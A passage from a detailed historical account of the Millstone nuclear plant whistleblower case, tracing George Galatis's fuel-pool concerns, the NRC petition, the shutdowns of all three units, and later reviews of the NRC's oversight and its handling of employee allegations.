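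The point about conservative calculations had some merit. The 1988 analysis had assumed that deposits were clogging the heat exchangers, and had ignored the heat that the pool lost through evaporation and through its walls. The real water would have been cooler than the analysis predicted. But Northeast had chosen these assumptions to show the NRC that the pool would be safe even in unfavourable conditions. It had relied on them to get its licence amendment, so it could hardly reject them when they gave an unwelcome answer.

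The argument from experience, that the pool had never boiled, was weaker. Galatis was asking what would happen if the shutdown cooling system failed, and refuellings in which it kept working could not show that.

Another dispute at Unit 1 in the same years suggests that "professional differences" was not the whole explanation. An engineering supervisor concluded that a valve in the reactor's containment would leak after 22 years without maintenance. He set out two options, shutting the plant down or continuing to operate it, and the licensing department got him to list continued operation first. The department later wrote its own report declaring the containment sound. An outside firm tested the valve and found its reliability unacceptable, and the staff eventually voted 17 to 1 against the company's earlier position. The dispute had lasted three years, and a manager's memo on its lessons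 described staff as "reluctant and afraid".

The same supervisor appears to have backed Galatis over the fuel pool and sent him to meetings to resolve the issue. That supervisor and another lost their posts when Northeast reorganised its engineers in November 1993, though neither lost pay at once. The NRC reviewers concluded that the demotions were unlawful discrimination because the supervisors' work on safety issues had contributed to them. Some of Galatis's managers took his concern seriously, and at least one seems to have been demoted partly for doing so.

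### The company tells the NRC

Northeast notified the NRC on 17 September 1993, about 18 months after Galatis first raised the problem, and filed its written event report on 18 October. The report described a hypothetical full-core offload that began 150 hours after shutdown. It did not mention that crews had started sooner at least seven times, an omission that the NRC eventually treated as a violation. The agency did not penalise the delay itself, reasoning that the company had unloaded no fuel in the meantime and had reported promptly once its contractor's analysis was ready.

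By October Galatis was writing to John Opeka, who ran the nuclear group, and to Bernard Fox, the company's president. Opeka objected to Galatis's abrasive tone but hired a second consulting firm, which also agreed with Galatis. The company then brought in Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official. In December Partlow questioned Galatis for four hours about his motives. Galatis compared the interview to a trial in which the prosecutor goes after the victim. Partlow changed his mind after seeing the technical reports. In March 1994 he sent Kacich two memos in which he supported Galatis, criticised the company for taking so long and suggested that it reward Galatis.

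By then Unit 1 had already gone through another refuelling. The NRC's *Millstone Nuclear Power Station Combined Inspection* (1994) records that the reactor shut down on 14 January and that crews unloaded fuel over the following weeks. They moved the full core in stages as a concession to Galatis, but Northeast had not modified the cooling system. On 22 April the NRC recorded a violation over the pool analysis but chose not to cite it, as with several earlier problems at Millstone. The NRC later acknowledged that it had not known how often crews had started unloading early and that a stronger response would have been justified.

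### First contacts with the NRC

The Office of Investigations opened a case on 6 May 1994. TIME reports that Galatis waited four months to hear from the investigator, Donald Driskill, and found him too relaxed. Driskill also discussed the allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called "inadvertent". When Galatis's lawyer complained that the company was harassing his client, Driskill suggested he talk to the company's lawyer, whom he described as "a really nice guy".

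Galatis also came to doubt the agency's independence. In Northeast's files he found a draft NRC inspection report on the fuel pool, which someone at the agency had emailed to the company's licensing department. He also found documents suggesting that NRC staff had known about the full-core offloads for years.

In June 1995 Jim Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Unit 1, visited the site to discuss the concerns with Kacich's staff. He would not meet Galatis. The group considered two ways to bring the practice within the rules. Northeast could apply for a licence amendment, which meant NRC review and public comment, or it could update the plant's safety documents itself. Updating the documents was quicker, but it was lawful only if the practice did not raise an unreviewed safety question, and Galatis had argued since 1992 that it did. Andersen told the company that an amendment was "the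 cleaner way to go", but DeBarba and Kacich were not sure they had time to get one before the next refuelling, due in October.

On 10 July Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector in support of Galatis. Less than a week later a human resources officer called him in. By his account, she told him he was not a team player and went through the company's termination policies. She called that account "slanted" but would not discuss the meeting.

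On 28 July Northeast applied for the amendment, which could make the full-core offload part of its licence before the October refuelling if the NRC approved it. By then Galatis had spent three years raising his concern privately, first inside the company and then with the NRC. On 21 August he and a campaign group, We the People, filed a public 2.206 petition asking the agency to suspend Unit 1's licence.

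## From petition to shutdown, August 1995 to December 1996

According to the Federal Register (1999), Galatis and We the People asked the NRC to revoke Unit 1's licence until the plant was in full compliance, and to keep it suspended for 60 days after that. They accused Northeast of using false statements to obtain two earlier licence amendments, and asked the agency to refuse the amendment the company had applied for on 28 July. On 28 August, according to the NRC, they added concerns about Units 2 and 3 and about Seabrook, a Northeast plant in New Hampshire.

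The national press picked up the story within days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* quoted a federal official as saying this might be the first time a utility employee had sought government help to close a plant he helped oversee. Galatis told the newspaper that bringing the pool up to standard would cost Northeast $5 million to $15 million, while moving the full core could save it about $18 million and 30 days. TIME later reported a saving of only about two weeks, so these figures are rough. A company spokesman replied that Northeast took the petition seriously and was already asking the NRC to amend its licence. Stephen Comley, who ran We the People, said, "This is not so much Millstone as the NRC not doing its job."

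### The challenge to the licence amendment

The request to refuse the amendment used the wrong procedure. Anyone objecting to a proposed licence amendment has to request a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges, instead of filing a 2.206 petition. TIME reported that on 26 October, two months after the petition, William Russell, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, told the petitioners that the request was "outside of the scope" of the relevant rules.

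Russell evidently dismissed only the part of the petition about the amendment, because his staff went on working on the rest, though the magazine's account reads as if he had dismissed all of it. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, told the commissioners in January that the staff would hold a public hearing on the petition near the plant and aimed to decide it in July. The petitioners received a first, partial decision on 26 December 1996, sixteen months after they filed.

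We the People had already asked in late September for a licensing board hearing. Donald Del Core and two regional groups, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, joined the request. They argued that the amendment would significantly increase the risk of an accident (Federal Register, 1995). Northeast and the NRC's staff opposed the request.

It did not delay the amendment. The staff had published a proposed finding on 30 August that the change involved "no significant hazards". When the NRC makes that finding, it can issue an amendment first and hold any hearing afterwards.

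The board ruled on 7 February 1996, three months after the amendment took effect. Its decision, printed in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1996), dealt almost entirely with who could take part. The judges turned away the two regional groups, which had not named any member they represented. They admitted Del Core, who lived within 20 miles of Millstone and owned property closer to it. We the People had missed a deadline to prove that local members wanted it to represent them, but the judges used their discretion to admit it. They reasoned that the group had consulted Galatis about the offloads and might have information the board could not get otherwise.

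Del Core and We the People then had 30 days to submit at least one specific objection that the board could accept for hearing. The board ordered the case closed on 15 April. Hoyle (1996), in *Licensing Board's Order Terminating Proceeding Dated April 15, 1996*, informed the parties that the commissioners had declined to review that order, which became final on 27 May. The amendment had been in force throughout.

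### Unit 1 shuts down to refuel

Galatis kept looking for evidence while he waited. On 6 October he went to Northeast's document room and asked for the operators' logs on microfilm. TIME reports that the logs confirmed what he had heard about the early starts.

By then Senator Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, local congressman Sam Gejdenson and town officials were asking whether the plant was safe. On 17 October, a resident of nearby Niantic wrote to President Clinton about the offloads. Don Miller, a senior vice president at the company, warned employees in a memo that "experienced antinuclear activists" meant to close the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs. One colleague, who had a daughter, told Galatis that he was taking food out of her mouth.

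DeBarba set up a task force to get the pool ready for the refuelling, but kept Galatis and Betancourt off it. Its members found six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised, and DeBarba hired extra staff to fix them in a few weeks.

Northeast shut Unit 1 down on 4 November for a refuelling it expected to take 50 days. It did not yet have permission to move the full core. The NRC (1996) later explained that it had called a public meeting in Waterford for 8 November, at short notice, because of growing public interest. At the meeting, NRC staff described the new safeguards but would not discuss how Northeast had refuelled the reactor in the past, because two NRC offices were still investigating that.

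The NRC granted the amendment the next day. It required the 100-hour delay and two working cooling trains, limited the pool water to 140°F (60°C), and required Northeast to rewrite the FSAR to describe the practice. Crews started moving fuel the following morning and finished on 19 November, while NRC inspectors monitored the work.

Galatis had therefore failed to stop the refuelling. On Northeast's schedule, Unit 1 would have been ready to restart around Christmas.

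### The demand for sworn assurances

The NRC's acting Inspector General presented his preliminary findings at a public meeting in New London on 5 December. He said Northeast might have violated its licence and that its refuelling might not have matched the FSAR. He issued his final report, in which he also criticised the NRC's staff, on 21 December.

A week after the meeting, the NRC sent Northeast a letter under section 50.54(f) of its rules. This section lets the agency require a licensee to answer questions in writing and under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Russell, who signed the letter, told Northeast to describe what it had done to ensure that it would run Unit 1 in accordance with its licence, the NRC's regulations and the FSAR. The answer was due at least seven days before the reactor restarted. One copy of the letter is dated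 12 December, but later NRC documents give the date as 13 December.

Unit 1 was already out of service, so the deadline worked as a condition for restarting it. Russell did not order Northeast to keep the reactor shut, and a letter of this kind would not have closed a running plant.

TIME described the letter as a demand for a complete review of every system to prove that every part of the plant was safe. Russell's wording was narrower, because he asked about compliance and did not specify how Northeast should check it. The difference was smaller in practice, because no executive could honestly swear that the company would follow the FSAR without first comparing it with the plant.

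Russell also wrote in the letter that the NRC had based its approval of full-core offloads in the new amendment on design changes, revised procedures and tighter controls that "did not exist during prior refueling activities". This answered an argument Northeast might have made, that the amendment suggested the earlier offloads had been acceptable too.

Meanwhile, according to Taylor, the NRC assigned more staff to Millstone in December and began reviewing how it and Northeast had handled employees' concerns there. In January its senior managers decided to send a team to inspect how the company dealt with equipment that was defective or did not match its design.

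### The watch list

Those managers met twice a year to compare the performance of nuclear plants and list the ones that needed closer attention. On 31 January 1996 the NRC (1996) announced that they had added all three Millstone units to this watch list, which then contained seven reactors.

A plant's category on the list determined whether it could keep running. Callan (1997), in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*, explains that Category 2 plants could operate, but had weaknesses that warranted more NRC attention until their owners showed a period of better performance. Category 3 plants had weaknesses serious enough to warrant keeping them shut, and could restart only with the commissioners' approval. Millstone entered the list in Category 2, so Units 2 and 3 stayed in operation.

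### How Units 2 and 3 closed

Northeast shut down Unit 2 on 20 February because of a fault in its high-pressure safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. The pumps first draw clean water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to water that has spilled from the break and collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Northeast concluded that debris in this water might clog the valves that control the flow to the reactor. The fault affected both of the system's trains, so neither could back up the other.

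During the shutdown, the company found that the sump screens would let through larger debris than the design allowed. Nuclear Engineering International says Unit 2 closed because of the sump screens, but the NRC cites the valves. The faults are connected, since finer screens would have kept more debris away from the valves.

Two days later, one of Northeast's own teams completed a report, known as ACR 7007, on why Unit 1's FSAR contained so many errors. The team found that the company "did not see" the FSAR "as a document that was required to be accurate". Employees had been warning managers about weaknesses in it since 1985. Managers had made formal commitments to the NRC to correct them, but had carried these out partly, ineffectively or not at all. The company's oversight groups had not pointed out the pattern. The team warned that Units 2 and 3 and Haddam Neck might have the same problems.

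TIME's cover story about Galatis appeared in the issue dated 4 March. On 7 March the NRC (1996) sent Northeast two more demands for sworn information, both based on ACR 7007. Northeast had to answer for Unit 2 before restarting it. Unit 3 and Haddam Neck were still running, so the company had 30 days to explain how it would deal with the report's conclusions there. Russell acknowledged that NRC inspections had not found design problems at these two plants comparable to those at Units 1 and 2.

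An NRC team made its first inspection visit to Unit 3 from 11 to 29 March. Northeast shut the reactor down the next day because of faulty valves on the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The valves were supposed to seal pipes that pass through the containment wall, but they did not meet NRC requirements. Soon afterwards the company found that it had not properly allowed for high temperatures when calculating the stresses on a spray system that cools the containment after an accident. Both faults had existed since the reactor began operating more than ten years earlier.

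In a letter on 4 April, the NRC (1996) listed other problems the inspectors had found. Workers had left plastic shipping plugs in Rosemount transmitters, although the manufacturer's instructions said to replace them with steel ones. Northeast identified 96 transmitters that needed correction. Paul Blanch had spent years pressing the NRC over a different defect in Rosemount transmitters. The inspectors also found a weak battery that workers had charged before eight of its monthly tests in 1995. Russell withdrew the 30-day request for Unit 3 and instead required sworn answers at least seven days before restart, as he had for the other two reactors.

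### From Category 2 to Category 3

In May the NRC asked for more detail and moved the deadlines forward. Northeast had to give its sworn answers within 30 days for the unit it wanted to restart first, and at least 60 days before restarting each of the others. It chose Unit 3, the newest of the three.

The company's first answer, on 20 June, listed 881 design and configuration deficiencies and proposed correcting 378 of them before restarting Unit 3. By 2 July the total had risen to 1,187, and the number to correct before restart to 597. Northeast had chosen those items because they could affect whether equipment worked, raise an unreviewed safety question, or show that the plant and its procedures did not match the FSAR. The length of the full list does not by itself show that the plant was dangerous, because many entries could be errors on paper.

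On 25 June the NRC's staff briefed the commissioners on the watch list and still had Millstone in Category 2. Three days later the commissioners told the staff to move it to Category 3. The NRC (1996) announced that no other plants were in that category. Northeast's main obligation before restarting had been to submit satisfactory answers to the staff, but after the move it also had to persuade the commissioners.

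### The order for an independent check

Shirley Jackson, a physicist who had become the NRC's chairman in July 1995, visited Millstone in early August 1996 and announced that Northeast would have to pay for an outside check of its repairs. NRC staff met the company on 12 August, Northeast sent its commitments the next day, and on 14 August the NRC issued a confirmatory order, which makes a company's commitments legally binding. The order took effect at once because Northeast had agreed to it and waived its right to a hearing.

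Northeast was already running a large programme to compare its reactors with their licensing bases and correct the differences. The NRC did not trust the result, because the company had known since 1991 that its oversight was weak and had not fixed it. The order therefore required Northeast to hire a team of engineers with no connection to the company or its design contractors. The NRC had to approve the members and their plan, and would consider whether any member had worked on Northeast's design reviews or had a financial interest in the company.

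The team would begin at each unit only after Northeast had finished looking for problems there, so that it tested the company's work instead of doing it. It would examine every modification made to selected systems since the original licence, checking that the equipment, procedures and test records agreed with the design. It had to send its findings to Northeast and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. Northeast then had to reply to each finding in writing and explain any disagreement. No unit could restart until the NRC was satisfied with the team's check.

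Northeast's programme covered 88 systems at Unit 3, while the outside team would examine a sample of four in detail, some of which were groups of related systems. According to Callan, the NRC chose two of the four. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, which the state legislature had created that year, chose the other two from a list that the NRC supplied. If the team found significant problems that Northeast had missed, it would examine more systems.

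This order covered engineering. On 24 October the NRC (1996) issued a second order, about the treatment of employees who raised concerns, which also required outside oversight. In November it created a Special Projects Office to handle all its licensing and inspection work at Millstone. None of the three reactors had restarted by the end of the year.

### What closed the reactors

Millstone Units 1 and 2 shut down before TIME's cover story appeared, so the story could not have closed them, although it is commonly credited with closing Millstone. The table includes Northeast's Haddam Neck plant, which closed in 1996.

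| Plant | Date it shut down | Immediate reason | Timing relative to TIME's cover date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone Unit 1 | 4 November 1995 | Scheduled refuelling | 121 days before |
| Millstone Unit 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could clog safety injection valves | 13 days before |
| Millstone Unit 3 | 30 March 1996 | Faulty containment isolation valves | 26 days after |
| Haddam Neck | 23 July 1996 | Design fault in a containment cooling system | 141 days after |

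Unit 1 shut down for a refuelling that Northeast had scheduled long before, and the other plants shut down because Northeast had found that safety equipment might not work. None of these immediate reasons involved publicity. It is harder to explain why people found these faults when they did, and why a 50-day refuelling turned into a shutdown of more than a year.

The petition and the Inspector General's work explain most of why Unit 1 stayed shut. Russell began his December letter by describing the petition, then cited the Inspector General's public statement of the week before. The Inspector General had investigated after the petition arrived, although Taylor adds that the Inspector General was also following up "other allegations". Later NRC accounts say only that "an NRC investigation" had found potential violations. They omit the Inspector General's role and the pressure his public statement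 put on the agency. Without these events, Northeast would probably have restarted Unit 1 under its new amendment around the turn of the year.

Galatis had asked the NRC to deny the amendment and suspend the licence. It granted the amendment and never suspended the licence, but it did demand sworn assurances, which TIME called the global examination he had wanted two years earlier.

Concerns about Unit 1 spread to Units 2 and 3 mainly because of Northeast's own work. After the December letter, the company began comparing Unit 1 with its FSAR. In ACR 7007, it explained the errors in the FSAR and warned about the other reactors. Russell based the NRC's letters of 7 March on ACR 7007, which Northeast had completed on 22 February, although the letters came only three days after the date on TIME's cover.

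The inspection of Unit 3 also started soon after the article, but the NRC (1996) attributes it to the watch list decision in January. The inspection probably contributed to the shutdown. Northeast found the faulty valves itself, but only after missing them for ten years, and in the same month that NRC inspectors were examining the auxiliary feedwater system. Neither the NRC nor Northeast has documented whether the company's engineers were checking those valves because of the inspection.

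The shutdown of Unit 2 is harder to explain. The fault in its injection valves had nothing to do with the fuel pool, and Northeast shut the unit down before finishing ACR 7007. The company may have been looking harder for problems because of the NRC's attention to Unit 1, or it may have found the fault during routine work.

The influence of politicians is also hard to measure. Dodd, Gejdenson and local officials were asking questions before the November meeting and probably helped to bring it about. NRC staff stayed in close contact with Dodd, Gejdenson and Joseph Lieberman, Connecticut's other senator, and Jackson wrote to all three on the day of the August order. Yet the NRC did not cite a request from any of them as a reason for the letters, the watch listing or the order. That does not rule out private pressure, since agencies seldom cite it as a legal ground.

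Press coverage could have had some effect well before March. The Christian Science Monitor reported the petition in August, and TIME's journalists interviewed Jackson and the acting Inspector General before the cover story appeared. The cover story reports that Jackson had already ordered a new study of whistleblowers and a review of refuelling at all 110 American reactors, with results due by April.

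If TIME made a difference, it was most likely to the commissioners' decision in June. They overruled their staff's classification within three days, and the announcement gave no reason beyond the definition of Category 3. By then Millstone was a national story, and leaving it in a category for plants that were fit to operate would have been hard to defend. But Northeast had also sent its list of 881 deficiencies five days before the staff briefing, and the list alone might have persuaded the commissioners.

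Other accounts place the causes much earlier. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997) blamed cost cutting by Northeast's senior managers and an "arrogant" management style, and said the NRC shared responsibility for letting the problems continue for years. Nuclear Engineering International dates the decline in Millstone's performance to the early 1990s. The NRC later gave a similar explanation, saying that managers had neither set high standards nor encouraged workers to report safety problems. Although years of neglect produced the more than a thousand deficiencies, the petition helps to explain why anyone went looking for them in the winter of 1995.

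By August 1996 the fuel pool had become a minor part of the case. In its order for an independent check, the NRC listed more than two dozen examples of design problems at the three reactors. One was an undocumented change that had let a pipe at Unit 2 freeze and disabled both trains of the system that supplies cooling water from outside the plant. The order included one short paragraph on the early full-core offloads that Galatis had challenged.

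## What the reviews found about the NRC's own conduct

Between late 1995 and the spring of 1997, the NRC's Inspector General, several groups of NRC staff and congressional auditors examined how the agency had handled Millstone. They found three kinds of failure. Sometimes a warning never reached the NRC, because workers were afraid to speak or because information was lost between agencies. Sometimes NRC staff had the information but did not recognise what it meant, and sometimes they understood the problem but did not act. Each failure needs a different remedy. A confidential hotline can bring in warnings from frightened workers, but it does not help when inspectors have already seen a practice and think the licence allows it.

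### What NRC staff knew about the offloads

The Inspector General opened case 95-77I in response to the August 1995 petition, which accused the NRC of knowingly letting Northeast break its licence for 20 years. The NRC lists his final report, dated 21 December, as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate - Millstone Unit 1*.

Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, had already summarised the Inspector General's findings in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, which the NRC (1995) placed in its public files. The agency's regional staff knew that Unit 1 moved its full core to the pool during refuelling, but told the Inspector General they had not known this conflicted with the FSAR. Headquarters staff had opportunities to evaluate the practice but did not.

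Congressman Sam Gejdenson quoted more of the report in a letter to Jackson on 2 January 1996, also in the NRC's files. The resident inspectors had received no guidance or briefing specific to Millstone and did not know the parts of the FSAR that covered refuelling. They often assumed the licence allowed full-core offloads because they had seen them at other plants. Gejdenson acknowledged that the documents were long, but wanted the NRC to require its inspectors to show they knew the most relevant parts.

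The inspectors could see the practice and headquarters had the analysis it accepted in 1989, but neither group compared the two.

But unfamiliarity with the FSAR can explain the NRC's inaction only until October 1993, when Northeast itself reported that Unit 1 had operated outside its design basis. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) recounts that the NRC followed up that report in several inspections between April 1994 and September 1995. By the time NRC staff recorded the uncited violation in April 1994, at least some of them understood that the company's analysis had been inadequate, so the agency's failure from then on was that it did not act on what they knew.

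### Whether anyone colluded

Galatis had come to doubt the NRC's independence from Northeast, partly because NRC staff seemed to have known about the offloads for years. The Inspector General confirmed that regional staff had known, but found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover up refuelling matters.

That finding was too narrow to establish that the agency kept a proper distance from the company. The draft inspection report that someone emailed to Northeast and the investigator's disclosure of Galatis's allegations both suggest that some NRC staff were too close to the company. Despite the finding, Jackson told Senator Lieberman that the NRC should have paid attention to the refuelling practices sooner.

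Campaigners made a broader charge, that the industry had captured its regulator. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* points out that fees from licensees and applicants paid for nearly all of the NRC's work. It also cites a 1993 Inspector General report in which inspectors said they missed out on rewards and promotions if they found violations. Capture can happen without a conspiracy, because inspectors who expect no thanks for finding problems have little reason to look hard. However, the group was advocating a position and drew its examples from many plants. It offered no evidence that such pressure led Millstone's inspectors to overlook the FSAR.

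### The same mismatch at other plants

The NRC (1996) checked whether other plants had refuelled in ways their licences did not allow. For each of the 110 operating reactors, its staff used the FSAR, licence amendments, operating limits and correspondence to piece together the licensing basis for cooling the fuel pool. They looked for words such as "normal" or "emergency" that implied how often crews would move a full core. They also noted the delay time, pool temperature and cooling equipment that each analysis assumed. Then they visited the plant or its owner's offices and compared the licensing basis with the procedures crews followed.

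The results, published in May 1996, list 81 reactors that routinely moved the full core and 29 that moved only part of it. Fifteen of the 81, at nine sites, had to change their licensing basis or their practice. Millstone Unit 1 was one. The others were Cooper, Summer, Vogtle Unit 1 and the reactors at McGuire, North Anna, Oconee, South Texas and Turkey Point. Some of the companies had noticed the conflict themselves. All the companies fixed it or promised to do so before the next refuelling.

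An inspector who assumed that the licence allowed full-core offloads would therefore have been right at 66 of the 81 reactors that routinely did them. The mistake was easy to make, and inspectors could catch it only by reading the documents for their own plant. The survey also shows that the NRC could have found the problem without a whistleblower, because its staff checked the whole industry in about five months using licensing documents and the plants' own procedures.

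The staff did not think the pools posed an undue risk. They thought full-core offloads could be good for safety, because an empty reactor vessel is less hazardous to maintenance workers. But they found weak control of delay times at a number of plants, and at ten more sites the FSAR lacked recent information that existed elsewhere in the licensing documents. They also conceded that the NRC had approved pools under different criteria over the years, so two plants that complied with their limits could have quite different safety margins.

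Jackson had meanwhile asked for a wider study of how the NRC could have recognised the problem earlier. A task group of staff from two headquarters offices and Region III, which does not oversee Millstone, reviewed the investigations and inspections and reported in September 1996. Thompson, the NRC's acting executive director, followed with policy proposals in February 1997.

The task group concluded that some NRC staff, like some licensees, did not clearly understand what a licensing basis was. Both had difficulty finding the relevant documents, and they did not always use them when inspecting or changing a plant. Thompson acknowledged that the NRC had trouble retrieving information from its own records, which limited its ability to check independently whether a plant complied.

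The NRC contributed to the trouble by neglecting its rule that companies periodically update their FSARs. It had not made them include all new information about a plant's design. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Commissioner Dicus (1997) wrote that the agency had failed to implement the rule "for reasons that remain unclear to me". She thought enforcing it from the start could have spared the NRC much of the work it now faced. Even so, she wanted to give companies two more update cycles before penalising them, because a rush to correct documents could distract them from more important safety work.

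Thompson had a similar worry about inspectors. The NRC had budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 special inspections of plant designs. If it also made inspectors check every commitment regardless of importance, they would have less time to watch plants operate. The task group had found few safety-significant problems across the industry, though the special inspections at Northeast's plants found significant ones.

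### How the NRC treated people who complained

The Inspector General and the task group had concentrated on refuelling and licensing documents. On 12 December 1995 James Taylor, then the executive director, ordered a separate review of how Northeast and the NRC had handled employees' concerns at Millstone since 1985. He called the reviewers the Millstone Independent Review Group, but by his own account he gave the job to the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whose work at Millstone was in question.

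The group studied selected cases in depth and conducted more than 40 interviews with NRC staff, Northeast's managers, and current and former employees. In August 1996 it discussed its preliminary findings privately with allegers before presenting them publicly to the company. The NRC published its conclusions that October.

The group blamed Northeast's senior managers for a workplace that did not tolerate dissent. Managers already knew about every problem the group identified, often from the company's own assessments. The group also criticized the NRC, where it found an attitude that allegations were "a necessary burden which detracted from more important responsibilities". It listed six problem areas in the agency's handling of allegations, and thought that all six might extend beyond Millstone. *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (Thompson, 1997)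 contains the clearest examples, along with the group's recommendations and the staff's replies.

The group first criticized the NRC for inadequate sensitivity and responsiveness to claims of discrimination. It warned against "averaging them away" by pointing to other employees who had no complaint. The NRC's 1990 interviews at Millstone, which reportedly persuaded it that there was no chilling effect, fit this description. One confirmed case can frighten a whole department, even if many people say they are content. The group wanted the NRC to treat every discrimination claim as a possible safety issue, even if the worker's original technical concern seemed minor.

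A second weakness was poor follow-up after the NRC had found discrimination. Some companies denied or played down the finding in their replies, and the group thought the agency should challenge them and check that they had made the changes they promised. It also suggested that the NRC name one office to oversee this work. Follow-up remained a problem at Millstone. In 1999 the Inspector General found that staff had first concluded that some 1996 dismissals were probably discriminatory, then reversed themselves, according to the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999).

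The third problem was unclear enforcement, which the group illustrated with a single case at Millstone. NRC staff believed that company officers had either taken part in discrimination or known about it, but did not think the evidence was strong enough to order their removal. Instead, the staff stated their opinion in the covering letter and demanded more information. They considered this aggressive, but to the worker who had suffered the discrimination, it looked as though the NRC had accused senior people and then let them off. The staff promised to match their letters to their penalties more carefully, but objected that one case did not show a general weakness. The group also criticised terse replies to allegers who challenged the NRC's conclusions.

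The fourth area was inspection. Like Lieberman's team, the group distrusted the answers that workers gave when inspectors asked them directly about raising concerns. It recommended that inspectors stop recording "no apparent chilling effect" at any plant with unresolved discrimination claims. The staff accepted this but doubted that anyone could quantify workers' trust.

The fifth problem was the NRC's cumbersome relationship with the Department of Labor. Under this heading, the group objected that the NRC's Office of Investigations let company lawyers attend its interviews with employees. The company could then use what it learned to defend itself, while the worker's lawyer had no access to that information. Thompson replied that the interviews were voluntary and that employees could choose the company's lawyer to represent them. If the NRC refused to allow that lawyer, he said, it would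 have to do without the interview or issue a subpoena, which would give the employee a right to a lawyer anyway. He proposed only that investigators contact employees directly, before the employees asked for a lawyer.

The last problem was how the NRC ran its allegation programme. The group wanted better training and faster completion of the reforms that James Lieberman's team had recommended in 1994. One was a brochure explaining the allegation process to nuclear workers. Three years later the NRC had printed it, but was giving it only to people who had already raised a concern. The agency had also rejected several recommendations, including the larger fines and the "holding period" for workers who alleged retaliation.

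NRC staff pointed out that all the allegations the group examined in detail dated from before these reforms took effect. The group agreed that earlier reform might have prevented some of the failures. The group had therefore judged the old system and could not establish whether the new one worked.

### Finding the few serious allegations

The group also found that the "vast majority" of concerns at Millstone had little safety significance. Many involved potentially important faults in procedures, quality assurance or equipment tagging, and a few turned out to be significant for safety.

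These proportions help explain why staff came to see allegations as a burden, but they also make that attitude dangerous. To use invented numbers, if five out of 200 allegations were serious, a reviewer who assumed that every complaint was trivial would be right 97.5 per cent of the time and miss all five. It is therefore more useful to ask how many of the serious allegations a sorting system catches than how often it is right.

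Staff also have to sort allegations before anyone knows which are true. They can sensibly start by asking what could happen if an allegation were correct, then check enough to see whether it might be. The missing heat calculation that Galatis noticed could easily have looked like a paperwork error until someone asked what would happen if the shutdown cooling system failed.

Minor complaints might still reveal something about a plant if there are enough of them. To test this, Thompson's staff looked at four of the five plants with the most allegations in the first eight months of the 1996 fiscal year. They left out Millstone, which had the most, because the NRC was already examining it closely. At St Lucie in Florida, allegations rose from three in 1993 to 44 in 1996, yet NRC inspectors who visited in May 1996 judged the company's internal concerns programme effective. At Watts Bar in Tennessee,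 allegations fell from 64 in 1992 to 32 in 1996, partly because construction was ending and people were leaving the site.

The NRC staff concluded that they could not tell from the number of allegations whether a workplace was healthy. That number depends on how many people work at a plant, whether they fear for their jobs, how well they know the NRC's process and how many problems they have seen. The staff wanted to compare it with the number of concerns workers raised inside the company. If many workers went to the NRC and few to their employer, they probably did not trust the employer.

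### Warnings that never arrived

The Millstone group could study only complaints that someone had made. In March 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on whether nuclear workers had enough protection to come forward. Its auditors interviewed officials, workers who had alleged discrimination, managers at three licensees, and lawyers for both sides. They also analysed case records from the NRC and the Department of Labor.

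GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) credits the NRC with improvements. The agency had created the post of allegation advisor, set deadlines for writing to allegers, and begun to investigate more cases of discrimination itself. Between May and July 1996, the share of newly opened cases it rated high priority rose from 37 to 81 per cent. But its investigators had asked for more staff to handle the extra work and had not received them by December.

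The NRC still had no good way to find out whether workers felt free to speak. Lieberman's team had commissioned a study from the research organisation Battelle, which recommended a postal survey of workers at a sample of plants. In November 1994 NRC staff advised against the survey because of its cost and because they expected other reforms to provide the same information. According to GAO, the Millstone group later found that NRC inspectors generally underestimated the chilling effect at plants and were not qualified to assess it on their own.

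The NRC did not always learn how the Department of Labor had decided a case. The auditors examined 217 cases that the Secretary of Labor had decided since the start of fiscal year 1994, and found that the NRC had no record of the decision in 22 of them. Only one of the 22 was a finding of discrimination, but the NRC's policy was to keep its own enforcement open until it heard the result. Another 74 of the 217 cases ended in settlements, and the NRC did not systematically track how often each company settled. A company could therefore pay to end one complaint after another without a finding of discrimination against it.

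Workers considering a complaint could also see how long others had waited. In 164 recent cases, the Department of Labor's initial investigation took an average of 128 days, even longer than Lieberman's team had reported. Only 16 per cent of these investigations finished within the 30-day legal limit.

The NRC's own inspections could not easily make up for workers' fear of telling their managers about problems. The Project on Government Oversight quotes an earlier GAO finding that licensees were the first to identify all 16 significant events the NRC reported for 1993.

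### Problems the NRC knew about and tolerated

Two months later GAO reported on how the NRC responded to safety problems it knew about. At the request of Senators Lieberman and Biden, its auditors studied Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska, three sites with long histories of uncorrected problems. Inspection records showed that the company running each site had failed for years to find and fix its deficiencies. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), the NRC relied heavily on the companies' promises to improve, and forced them to correct the problems only after the companies themselves had shut the plants down.

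The auditors traced this patience partly to how the NRC judged safety. The agency had no precise definition of a safe plant and presumed that a plant was safe if it operated as designed and followed the regulations. Because the design included backup systems, NRC staff believed that a plant could remain safe even when some equipment did not work.

That reasoning holds only if the plant matches its design, and Millstone did not. Jackson told the auditors that inspectors had not known how far the plant had departed from its design because the NRC had stopped inspecting designs too early. Its staff had therefore tolerated known faults by relying on safety margins that nobody had checked.

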